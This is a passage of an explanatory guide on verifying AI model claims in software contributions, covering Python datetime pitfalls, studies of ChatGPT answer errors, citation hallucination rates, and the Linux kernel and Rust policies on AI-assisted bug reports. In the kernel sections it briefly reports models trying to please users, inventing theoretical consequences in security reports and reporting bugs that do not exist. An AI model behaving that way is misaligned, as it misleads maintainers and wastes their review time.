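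Suppose it is noon UTC and the computer's time zone is UTC+2. `utcnow()` returns 12:00 with no time zone. `timestamp()` then treats 12:00 as local time, which is 10:00 UTC, so the result is two hours (7,200 seconds) too low.

A minimal call confirms it. This command compares the model's answer with the correct timestamp while pretending that the computer is in South Africa, which is at UTC+2 all year:

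`TZ=Africa/Johannesburg python3 -c "import time; from datetime import datetime; print(datetime.utcnow().timestamp() - time.time())"`

On Linux or a Mac, it prints a number very close to -7200. Without the setting at the beginning, the result depends on the computer's time zone. On a machine set to UTC, as many servers are, the difference is almost zero and the model's code appears to work. A project's automated tests could pass for the same reason. Reading the documentation helps the contributor choose what to run, because it identifies the time zone as the thing to vary.

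Miguel Grinberg's *It's Time For A Change* shows the same mistake in the other direction. A time that should convert to 0 comes out as 18,000 because the computer is five hours behind UTC.

The behaviour has also changed between versions. Ganssle (2019) shows in *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp* that using `astimezone()` to convert a time without a zone caused an error in Python 2, while Python 3 assumes the time is local and converts it. An explanation based on Python 2 would therefore describe a safeguard that Python 3 lacks.

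The next check is for deprecation. Python's developers deprecated `utcnow()` in version 3.12 because it returns times without a zone, as Willison (2023) noted, and they plan to remove it. Python prints a warning when code calls it, but by default it hides such warnings if the call is in an imported file rather than the main program. Python's `-W error` option turns every warning into an error, so it is hard to miss.

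The recommended replacement is `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, which returns a time with a zone and so gives the correct timestamp. But a contributor who replaces every `utcnow()` may cause new problems. Willison first used the shorter `datetime.UTC`, and tests then failed on Python versions before 3.11. Python also cannot calculate the difference between a time with a zone and one without, so code that subtracts a stored time from the current one may stop working.

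A participant in the Python forum discussion *Why is datetime.utcnow deprecated?* recommends adding `.replace(tzinfo=None)` to the new call in programs that need times without a zone. This preserves the old behaviour, including the wrong result from `timestamp()`.

Calling a deprecated function isn't necessarily a bug. If a program only prints the result of `utcnow()`, or compares two such results, the output is correct. The contributor can suggest replacing the call before Python removes the function, but shouldn't report that the program shows the wrong time.

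The last check is on the package's publisher and history. `datetime` comes with Python, so it doesn't need this check. For any package from a registry, this check has to come before the others, even though it takes longer, because installing the package may run an attacker's code.

The safest method is to copy the install command from the library's own website or repository. That would have exposed `huggingface-cli`, because the makers of the tool give a different package name. If no such page exists, the contributor can check who published the package, when its first version appeared and whether the linked repository mentions it. A package is suspicious if it appeared last month under a name that models have recommended for a year. These checks cannot prove that a package is genuine, since an uploader can copy another project's description and link to its repository.

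### What compilers and type checkers miss

Software can do some of this checking. In languages such as Rust and Java, the compiler rejects calls to functions that do not exist or that take different parameters before the program runs. Python does not check this in advance, so an invented function in a rarely used part of a program may go unnoticed until that part runs. Type checkers such as mypy can catch many of these errors by comparing each call with what the library declares about its functions, but they can't help much when a library declares nothing.

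| Error | Compiler or type checker | Cheapest manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Usually catches it | Search the installed version |
| Wrong parameter | Catches a wrong name, number or type, but misses two swapped values of the same type | Read the signature |
| Call for another version | Catches it if the installed version lacks the function, but misses a change in behaviour | Read that version's documentation |
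| Wrongly described behaviour | Misses it | Read the documentation, then run a minimal call |
| Invented package | Reports it as missing, unless somebody has registered and the developer has installed it | Check the publisher and history before installing |

These tools have to use the same version of the library as the project. If a contributor's own computer has a newer one, the compiler will accept calls that fail for everybody else.

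Both `utcnow()` and its replacement return a `datetime`, so a type checker usually treats them alike. Some type checkers can report deprecated functions, but often only if the project turns this on. The earlier `split` example also passes type checking in both Python and JavaScript, because the two functions differ only in what the number means.

Recent models invent fewer names than older ones, and real functions used wrongly probably make up a growing share of their mistakes. In Cipollone and colleagues' tests, each new generation of GPT models invented fewer functions and also chose the wrong real one less often. But the wrong choices that remain still compile. A clean compile was never good evidence that a model had described a function correctly, and it now rules out fewer of the mistakes a contributor is likely to meet.

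## Technical questions put to a model, and whether developers notice wrong answers

Contributors can test a claim about a function by calling it. But they also ask what a standard requires, when a behaviour changed, why a project chose a design or what a long discussion concluded. Running code answers few of these questions, and the answers are usually in written sources. For years, many programmers took such questions to Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer them and vote on each other's answers.

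### Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT answers

In December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. They explained in a post, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, that too few of these answers were correct and that the wrong ones "typically look like they might be good". People could produce answers with almost no effort, and many posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them.

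The moderators also had a problem with volume, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. Users had posted thousands of these answers, and the site's volunteers could not keep up, since recognizing a bad one often took a close reading by somebody who knew the subject.

The ban covered every answer written with ChatGPT, including those the poster had tested. Moderators can't see whether somebody has checked an answer, so a rule against unchecked answers would have been hard to enforce. But to enforce the ban, moderators also had to guess who had used ChatGPT.

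Home Assistant, an open-source project for home automation, adopted a similar rule for its community a month later. Its *Want to help others?* (2023) argues that only an expert can detect the subtle errors in such answers, and that an expert wouldn't need AI to write the answer. This argument is less convincing when a newcomer can test the answer, for example by trying a suggested setting.

It is unclear whether the ban made Stack Overflow's answers more accurate. *Unraveling the Impact* compared the site with Reddit and found that people wrote their answers differently after the ban, but it analyzed language and votes, not correctness.

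### 517 answers and twelve readers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, measured how often ChatGPT answered programming questions incorrectly. They selected 517 Stack Overflow questions, about half of them posted before ChatGPT's release, with similar numbers of popular, average and unpopular ones. They gave each question's title, text and tags to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

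Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence. They compared each answer with the accepted human answer on Stack Overflow, and also consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Before dividing up the work, they practised on the same answers until their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.45 to 0.83. The labelling took about 216 hours of work.

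An answer counted as wrong if it contained any error, and 52% did. Of the wrong answers, 54% misunderstood the question or a concept in it, 36% stated something false, 28% contained faulty code and 12% misused a term. Many had more than one of these problems. One question was about a website that did not show its file-upload field. ChatGPT suggested correcting file paths and server permissions, while the human answer was to add an identifier to the field in the page's code.

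ChatGPT answered 45% of popular questions and 58% of unpopular ones incorrectly, a gap similar to the one between common and rare functions in API lookup. It was also wrong more often on questions posted after its release (58%) than on older ones (47%). Some of the incorrect answers had only a few wrong lines, so the share of useless answers was lower than the overall error rate of 52%.

Kabir and colleagues then tested whether readers noticed the errors. They recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students, and for each question showed them a ChatGPT answer and a human answer in random order with the same formatting. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and covered about five questions each.

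The 12 participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, although each had run code from at least one answer. They often missed errors when checking meant setting up a program or reading long documentation. Seven said that the clear, thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing the topic and catching the errors. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

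Participants could tell which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, but recognised a wrong answer only 61% of the time. Readers can therefore know that a model wrote an answer without knowing where the mistake is.

Participants preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With so few participants, the difference between 77% and 63% may be due to chance.

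The 52% error rate is out of date because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The 39% figure may hold up longer because it depends partly on the readers. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are probably harder to notice.

### What a citation can get wrong

Current models can search the web and cite what they find, so readers have something to check. But a cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it but be out of date.

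A citation to a source that does not exist is the easiest error to detect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. (Deep research agents search many pages and write a report with references.) A contributor can check a link by opening it, though a dead link may only mean that the page has moved. For a cited commit, `git show <hash>` displays the commit if it exists in the contributor's copy of the repository.

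A working link does not show that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim and another 28.1% supported it only in part. A model, GLM-5.1, judged this from titles and abstracts. When it rechecked 149 citations against the full text, 16.1% lacked support, so using only titles and abstracts does not seem to have exaggerated the problem.

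Products differ in how often the pages they cite support their claims. In DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the rate was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can give readers false confidence in the claims they accompany.

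Suppose that a model invents 8 of 100 sources and that 16% of the other 92 don't support their claims. That makes about 23 bad citations, and a contributor who only opens the links will find only the 8 invented ones. The rates for software questions could be quite different, since these tests cover other fields.

In a software project, such a citation might be an issue in which a user complains about a feature, cited by a model that was asked why the project removed it. The maintainers may have had another reason, so the contributor should check the commit that removed the feature and the pull request discussion. In a long discussion, the contributor should also check who wrote a comment, because a model can present one participant's opinion as the project's decision. For a claim about a standard, the contributor has to read the standard itself, as in the check on evilginx's HTTP/3 report.

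An outdated source is harder to notice because the cited passage does support the claim. A model asked what LLVM means by an "extractive" contribution could accurately cite the first draft of LLVM's policy, although the current version uses the term more narrowly.

A recently posted answer can still be obsolete. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when posted. Only 20.5% were ever updated, even after another user pointed out the problem. Models can still find these answers when they search, so the contributor needs to know which software version a source describes as well as when it appeared.

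### Whether developers check

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of those who answered the question distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Two thirds had been frustrated by AI solutions that were almost right.

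Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question on trust, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow presents the results as a huge increase in trust, to 87%, but the 2025 and 2026 surveys offered different answer options. The 87% includes people who trusted AI for low-risk tasks only, who might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

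Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but only 16% visit Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer. The others may check elsewhere, since 63% look for specific answers in the code and 60% in documentation.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a smaller survey of almost 900 of the site's users in February 2026. Respondents used other online resources to check AI output and still found trust a major barrier.

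All these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked them against what respondents did. Stack Overflow ran the annual surveys and designed the February survey with OpenAI. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells models and Stack Overflow sells its archive to AI developers as verified knowledge. The annual samples are also not random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. These people may be more likely than other developers to look things up on Stack Overflow.

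Experiments show that people can check an answer and still rely on it when it is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants, who were not specifically developers, searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87% used a tool at least once, some did not check at all, and others checked by asking the same chatbot. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner.

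In a focus group for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student who was asked about verification described consulting a second model, which "kept giving similar answers". Another group member described a problem with Docker, a tool for packaging software, that grew worse because of a model's bad answers.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which adding explanations to an AI's answers could make people rely on it more, whether or not it was right. People relied on it less blindly when they had to work on the task before seeing its answer, although this took more effort. A contributor can do the same by writing down a guess, or opening the changelog, before asking the model.

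It may also help to look at the model's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge factual claims in cases where the model was unsure. Showing only the evidence, along with search results, was the one method that improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong. The study tested general fact-checking, but its result suggests that a contributor should send a maintainer the relevant passage and a link, not the model's verdict.

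None of these experiments followed contributors as they prepared a claim for a real project, so the evidence that developers miss errors is stronger than any estimate of how often unchecked answers reach maintainers.

### Tracing a changed default in NumPy

Suppose a program that reads saved data with `numpy.load`, a function in the Python numerical library NumPy, stops working after an update. A model's answer is that `numpy.load` has refused to load pickled objects by default since version 1.17. Pickle is Python's format for saving almost any object, and loading a pickle from an untrusted source is dangerous because it can run code.

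The contributor first opens the documentation for `numpy.load`, which takes a minute or two. The documentation places the change in version 1.16.3, not 1.17, and connects it to a vulnerability, CVE-2019-6446. The release notes for 1.16.3 also list the new default.

If the project still supports NumPy 1.16, a workaround that applies only from 1.17 onward would leave users of 1.16.3 with the error.

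Documentation and changelogs omit many smaller changes, so the contributor may have to search the commit history. In a full copy of NumPy's repository, this command looks for the new default:

`git log --all --oneline -S'mmap_mode=None, allow_pickle=False' -- numpy/lib/npyio.py`

The `-S` option finds commits that add or remove the given text, which here comes from the first line of the function. `--all` searches every branch. NumPy's developers changed the default on the main branch and copied the change to the branch for 1.16 fixes, so the change appears as two commits with different hashes.

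The next command lists the releases that contain a particular commit, oldest version first:

`git tag --sort=version:refname --contains COMMIT`

The contributor replaces `COMMIT` with a hash from the search. The first release containing the copy on the 1.16 branch is 1.16.3, while the first full release containing the main-branch commit is 1.17.0. Somebody who looked up only the main-branch commit would find a real commit that appears to confirm the model's mistake.

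The contributor can settle the question by running the following command with NumPy 1.16.2 and then with 1.16.3. Both versions need an old Python, such as 3.7.

`python3 -c "import numpy as np; np.save('t.npy', np.array([{'a': 1}])); print(np.load('t.npy'))"`

Version 1.16.2 prints the saved object. Version 1.16.3 stops with an error message that object arrays cannot be loaded when `allow_pickle=False`. The test has to save an object, because both versions load an array of ordinary numbers, so a test with one would miss the change.

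If neither the changelog nor the text search finds a change, the contributor can run the test on a release halfway between one that works and one that fails, then keep halving the remaining range until they find the release where the behaviour changed. With 32 releases to search, this takes about five tests. To learn why the behaviour changed, the contributor still needs the commit message or the discussion around it.

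The contributor can report the result in one sentence that a maintainer can check in minutes: "The default changed in 1.16.3, according to the release notes, and I see the error with 1.16.3 but not with 1.16.2."

### Claims that can stay unchecked

Contributors don't need to trace every answer this way. If a contributor asks how to make `git log` show the oldest commits first, and the model suggests `--reverse`, the quickest check is to try it. A wrong option would produce an error or the wrong order within seconds, and only the contributor would see the mistake.

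In general, a check is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, L is the time lost if nobody checks it first, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose p is 5%. If a wrong option costs the contributor one minute, the expected loss is three seconds, so a two-minute check beforehand isn't worth it. If the claim goes into a security report that takes a team 3.5 hours to refute, the middle estimate for curl, the expected loss is over ten minutes. A five-minute check is then worthwhile, even though the time it saves belongs to somebody else.

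Acting on a model's claim is a sufficient check only if doing so would expose an error. Suppose the model recommends passing `allow_pickle=True` to `numpy.load` and adds that this is harmless. The file will load, which shows that the setting works. But it will also load if it contains malicious code, so loading it doesn't show whether the setting is safe for files from strangers.

A model's wrong answer about why maintainers chose a design can also go unnoticed. A contributor can build a whole pull request on that answer, and because the code may still run well, they may not learn of the mistake until a maintainer explains why the project had rejected that approach.

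## The Linux kernel's procedure for bugs found with an assistant

The Linux kernel project has a nine-step procedure for people who use an AI assistant to find and fix bugs. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and manages a computer's memory, processors and devices. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel review them and often request several revisions.

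Suspected vulnerabilities normally go to a separate security team, whose workload has grown much as curl's has. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports, as saying that the team received two or three a week around 2024. Over the next year that rose to about ten a week, which Tarreau blames on AI slop. By early 2026 the team was receiving five to ten a day. Most were now correct, but the team needed more maintainers to handle them, and duplicate reports from different people were arriving every day.

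### From licences to bug reports

In 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed that the kernel include configuration files for coding assistants. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, fellow developer Vlastimil Babka called this premature. Babka wanted rules for humans first, fearing that developers would otherwise assume the files took care of everything.

At their summit late that year, the maintainers agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports.

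In *README*, Levin then proposed putting the rules in the kernel's README, the file that introduces the project. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, worried that the rules would grow to dominate a file meant for humans. Levin moved them to a separate document and left a notice in the README that AI assistants must read that document.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* first appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. Its first version covered licences, sign-off and attribution. Contributors sign off a patch by adding a line with their name, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. An assistant must not add this line, because only a human can legally make that statement. The human also has to review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line, or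 tag, named the model and any specialised analysis tools.

A contributor could follow all these rules and still report a bug that does not exist, because none of them required running anything.

That spring Tarreau wrote stricter rules for security reports. Tarreau (2026) explains in *Documentation* that reports nobody had verified by hand often lacked context and included speculation about the harm a bug could do. Reports were usually good when the reporter had verified both the bug and a proposed fix. But many reporters sent no fix, and Tarreau complained that the security team spent much of its effort "begging reporters for patch proposals". Most of these reporters were willing to write a fix but hadn't known it would help.

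The bug procedure followed a few months later and covers ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The stated reason for it is that maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The version of *coding-assistants* that Corbet (2026) was editing on 22 July did not include the procedure. A later version of the kernel documentation contains both the procedure and the Assisted-by tag, so developers added the procedure before they removed the tag that autumn.

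### The nine steps, followed with a missing network card

Suppose a contributor asks an agent to look for bugs in the kernel code that operates an industrial network card (its driver). The driver uses a timer to check the cable once a second. When an administrator unloads the driver, it cancels the timer with `timer_delete()` and then frees the memory that the cable check uses.

The agent finds that `timer_delete()` does not wait for a check that is already running on another processor, so that check could read or change the memory after the driver has freed it. The contributor does not own the card.

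As its first step, the agent must read all the kernel's documents on contributing, not just passages it finds by keyword. An agent that searched for "patch requirements" could learn that every patch needs a sign-off and add one without seeing the rule that forbids agents from doing so.

**Step 2 is to record the commit and locate the bug.** The commit ID identifies the exact version of the source code the agent examined, so maintainers can look at the same code and check whether somebody has fixed the bug since. They also don't have to search through older and newer versions, the way curl's maintainers had to because of evilginx.

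In **step 3**, the agent must try to write a reproducer for any nontrivial bug. For the network card, it could write a script that repeatedly loads and unloads the driver. But the driver starts its timer only after it finds a card, so the script would never reach the faulty code on the contributor's computer, which doesn't have the card. Somebody could write software that imitates the card, but for a rare device this might take longer than all the other steps together.

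The agent has to stop if the bug no longer looks real. For example, it might find an earlier line that makes the driver wait until any cable check has finished, in which case the bug does not exist and the contributor has nothing to report. A failed reproducer is not enough evidence here, because without the card it would fail even if the bug were real. The rule to stop is useful because an agent told to find a bug may otherwise report one that does not exist.

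**Step 4: write a fix.** In this example, the agent replaces `timer_delete()` with `timer_shutdown_sync()`, which waits for a running check to finish and prevents the timer from starting again. The current Linux kernel documentation requires a fix except in very rare cases, on the grounds that an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it.

It also recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning available. But if that reasoning was wrong, the fix will probably repeat the mistake, so a separate diagnosis from a fresh session is still worthwhile.

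**Step 5: build and test the fix.** The fix must compile without new warnings and pass `checkpatch.pl`, a script that looks for style problems and common mistakes. Compiling would catch a model's call to `del_timer_sync()`, a function name that current kernels no longer have. The agent must then verify the fix with the reproducer or by repeating the complete analysis, and discard it if it doesn't work.

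A contributor without the card can rely only on the repeated analysis. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because a model that misread the driver once may well misread it again, as GPT-6 Luna's repeated failures in the diagnosis experiments suggest.

In step 6, the agent commits the fix with a message that explains the problem and the solution. A "Fixes" line in the message names the commit that introduced the bug, which helps maintainers of older kernel releases decide whether they need the fix too. The agent has to search the driver's history to find that commit, and the history may also show why somebody wrote the code that way. The contributor should confirm with `git show` that the commit named in the "Fixes" line exists.

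**Step 7 is to find the maintainers.** The script `get_maintainer.pl` lists the people and mailing lists responsible for a file. A model relying on its training data might name somebody who left the project years ago.

In **step 8**, the contributor states what could not be done. The note could read: "The bug was found by reading the code. The patch builds without new warnings. I have no reproducer and have not tested the patch on hardware, because I don't own the card."

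**In step 9, the agent classifies the bug and leaves a human to send the patch.** The agent has to consult the kernel's threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand. Normally only an administrator can unload a driver, and an administrator already controls the computer. The bug is therefore probably an ordinary one, and the patch belongs on the public mailing list.

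The agent leaves this classification for the contributor to review and must never send anything itself. Tarreau had noticed the same kind of mistake that Mythos made with curl. Tarreau wrote that many AI-generated reports showed no understanding of the threat model and went to great lengths "inventing theoretical consequences". Tarreau also explained that people using automated tools were sending the security team many bugs they should have reported as ordinary ones.

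Even a real vulnerability found with AI may not stay secret for long. A May 2026 draft of the kernel's security rules told bug reporters to treat any bug they had found this way as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day.

### An incomplete check can still be useful

A stricter rule could require a working reproducer for every report. It would have stopped evilginx but would also exclude the bug in the network card driver. Someone who owns the card might test the patch in a few minutes once they know that nobody has tested it.

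If the contributor left out the note from step 8, a maintainer might merge the patch, assuming that somebody had tested it. Under the procedure, a contributor may leave a check incomplete but must say so. Even then, maintainers may ignore a report without a reproducer.

A proposed fix is useful even when it is wrong, because it shows the maintainer where the contributor thinks the fault is. A report that the driver has a timer problem leaves hundreds of lines to search, while a patch that replaces one function call identifies the suspected call. That benefit is lost if the patch only hides the symptom and the maintainer doesn't notice.

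### Kroah-Hartman's own bug hunting

By April 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, was using AI to look for bugs himself and had a kernel branch called "clanker" for this work. He began with code for sharing files over a network. According to It's FOSS, when he sent in fixes, he added a note asking reviewers not to rely on them until they had checked the work themselves.

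Kroah-Hartman gives a reason for the warning in his slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, where he puts the error rate of even the best models at 25%. If ten patches each had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, there would be only about a 6% chance that all ten were right. He presents the 25% figure as personal opinion, and the slides do not explain how he arrived at it, so it is best read as one experienced maintainer's impression.

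Kroah-Hartman also complains that models try to please the user, write too much in commit messages and add too many comments to code. But finding bugs has become cheap. He cites an unnamed person who had a model examine 200 targets in three days for about $10,000 and got 108 verified critical findings, at less than $100 each.

The procedure requires contributors to make an honest attempt at verification first. The note to reviewers then covers whatever remains unverified. Reviewers know Kroah-Hartman, and he has decades of experience in judging whether a kernel bug is plausible, but a newcomer who attached the same note to untested model output would be leaving all the checking to the reviewers.

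Kernel maintainers also use models for some reviewing. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), they run several leading models on each patch to filter out claims that one of them has made up. This will catch fewer of the mistakes that the models share, and it cannot replace a test on the missing network card.

### Bugs that resist reproduction

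The bug in the network card driver would be hard to reproduce even for somebody with the card. It appears only if the administrator unloads the driver while a brief cable check is running. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

If a single attempt triggers the bug with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

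1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10,000, ten attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the bug. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 attempts, which would take nearly 17 hours at two seconds each. A contributor who gave up after ten failed attempts would have almost no evidence that the bug was imaginary.

Testing the fix is just as slow. Even if the patch did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 attempts.

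Somebody with the card can often get around this by adding a short pause to the cable check, so that the driver almost always frees the memory while a check is running. The bug then appears within a few attempts. With the fix in place, unloading takes slightly longer and nothing goes wrong. The report has to mention the pause, because the test shows what happens when the events occur in that order but not how often they do so in an unmodified kernel.

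Reading the code can also help with such bugs. In *AI review?*, a programmer who comments on LWN as mb (2025) describes a bug involving several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. mb had hunted for the bug for two weeks before finding it with a model's help. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why maintainers might not want to reject every report that lacks a reproducer.

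Other bugs can be reproduced only by repeatedly restarting a real machine. Linus Torvalds needed 18 restarts to arrive at a one-line fix for one of these, even with a model's help, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*. A contributor with only one laptop can't always do the same, so it is fairer to require contributors to attempt a reproducer than to require them to produce one.

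### Rules that nobody loads

The procedure gives instructions to the assistant, which can follow them only if it has the text. An agent working in the kernel's source code may open the README and find the notice, but a chat model given a single pasted function will probably never receive it.

Corbet (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that, in his experience, "simple ignorance of the rules" was one of the main reasons people broke them.

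A written rule has not been enough to get many contributors to use the Assisted-by tag, even though adding it takes seconds and the patch docs warned that leaving it out could count against their work. By July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement because so many people ignored it. Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to follow it. *Documentation* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes the exchange.

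Christian Brauner, another developer, objected that naming the model in the tag gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. He proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet circulated the change but hesitated to apply it without a consensus, and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting the tags from patches.

Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, as in "LLM [triage, tests]". This would have been more useful for checking claims, because a reviewer could see that both the diagnosis and the tests came from a model. But contributors could still have left it out. A participant in the discussion *coding-assistants* pointed out that people can deny having used a model, and nobody can prove otherwise.

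In October 2026 Levin proposed removing the tag. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Kroah-Hartman had by then changed his mind and supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI were worth having even if some people ignored them. Torvalds rejected any rule against using particular tools and said that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever they use.

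The current document no longer mentions the tag, but contributors still have to disclose that they used an assistant. A separate document on generated content remains in force, and maintainers want the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, to explain how the patches were made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that it will later be hard to tell whether a model wrote a defective piece of code. That is a real loss, though a tag that appeared on only a tenth of commits would often have been misleading.

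The bug procedure is more likely to work than the tag because maintainers can check much of the result. They can run a reproducer, compile a patch and look up the commit in its "Fixes" line, even if the sender has never heard of the nine steps. If these things are missing, they can ignore the report. They cannot tell whether an assistant read the documentation, and they may have to take a contributor's word that a fix worked on a card the maintainers don't own.

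Babka originally worried that developers would leave everything to the instructions for their assistants. The sign-off rule prevents this, at least formally, by making the human who signs a patch responsible for it whether or not the assistant loaded the procedure.

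## Rust's policy: private questions are free, shared claims are not

The kernel's procedure consists mostly of instructions for the assistant. The Rust project also has instructions for assistants, but its main rule applies to people and depends on whether anyone else has to read what the model wrote.

Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors like the use-after-free bugs in curl. Its main repository, rust-lang/rust, contains the compiler, the standard library and rustdoc, which generates documentation pages from source code. Jynn Nelson, who posts as jyn514, proposed a policy for this repository in April 2026, in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026). The compiler, library, types, rustdoc and bootstrap (build system) teams adopted it that summer. The language design team did not, and projects in other repositories make their own rules. For example,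 the *AI POLICY* of rust-analyzer, a code-editing tool, requires people to describe issues in their own words and bars autonomous agents from opening them.

Like maintainers elsewhere, Nelson (2026) complains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that a polished pull request no longer shows effort or understanding. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August, and reviewers were already scarce before models made code easier to write. Some contributors pasted reviewers' questions into a model and pasted its replies back. Others wrote "Verification: git diff --check" in their pull requests, but that command looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers and doesn't test whether the code works.

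### Who sees the answer

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors use a model for anything if they are the only ones who see the output, and they don't have to mention it. They can ask how the compiler works or have the model criticise a draft. They can have it generate several solutions to a problem, learn from them, and then write their own from scratch. They can also have it summarise a long discussion, but they may not post the summary for others to read.

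| What the contributor does | Does the policy allow it? | Must they disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a model a question and keeps the answer private | Yes | No |
| Reports a bug that a model found | Yes, after personally verifying it | Yes |
| Quotes a model in a comment | Yes, if the quotation is marked and the comment makes sense without it | Yes, by marking the quotation |
| Posts a comment or issue that a model wrote | No | Disclosure does not make it acceptable |
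| Fixes a typo with a model | Yes | Yes |
| Submits other code that a model wrote | Only under the rules of an experiment | Yes |

This line is sensible for many questions, because the person who asks is also the one who loses time if the answer is wrong. But a wrong answer can harm other people even if the contributor never shares it. Suppose a contributor asks a model whether a function in the compiler can ever return an empty list, gets the wrong answer that it can't, and writes code by hand that crashes on an empty list. The bug then reaches everyone who uses the compiler.

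The policy is unclear about this case. Contributors don't have to disclose private questions, but a general guideline requires disclosure when somebody uses a model's output to make a decision that affects others. Either way, the contributor is responsible for the code and can't blame the model. Disclosure would not have prevented the crash, but reading the function might have.

### Bugs that a model found

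The policy allows contributors to look for bugs with a model as long as they personally verify each bug and disclose that they used a model. Reviewers who use a model to find flaws in someone else's unmerged code have the same duty.

The policy doesn't define "personally verify" but refers readers to the project's guidelines for fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by trying huge numbers of inputs. The kernel's procedure accepts an honest failure to write a reproducer if the contributor reports it. Rust's policy has no such exception, but Rust contributors need one less often because a compiler's input is a text file. Someone who suspects a bug can usually write a short program and compile it, without needing rare hardware.

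Suppose a contributor gives rustdoc's source code to a model, and the output describes a bug in which links to all the sections titled "Examples" on a page lead to the first one. The contributor can check this in a minute on the documentation page for `Vec`, Rust's growable list, which has many such sections. The link to the second one ends in `#examples-1` and leads to the right place, so the bug does not exist and the contributor has nothing to disclose or report.

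If the bug is real, the reporter has to write the description themselves. The policy bans comments, issue texts and pull request descriptions that were "originally created" by a model, even if someone edits them afterwards. The stated reason is that the first draft sets a style that is very hard to remove. A contributor may quote a model, but the rest of the comment has to make sense without the quotation.

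In a collection of opinions published by the Rust Project, one maintainer describes a report of a problem involving Bazel, a build tool that the project does not directly support. The report left out the input files that Bazel needs and instead included a model's "analysis" of the compiler's output. The analysis summarised so much that the maintainer could not work out what had originally happened. If the reporter had deleted the analysis to see what remained, the missing files would have been obvious.

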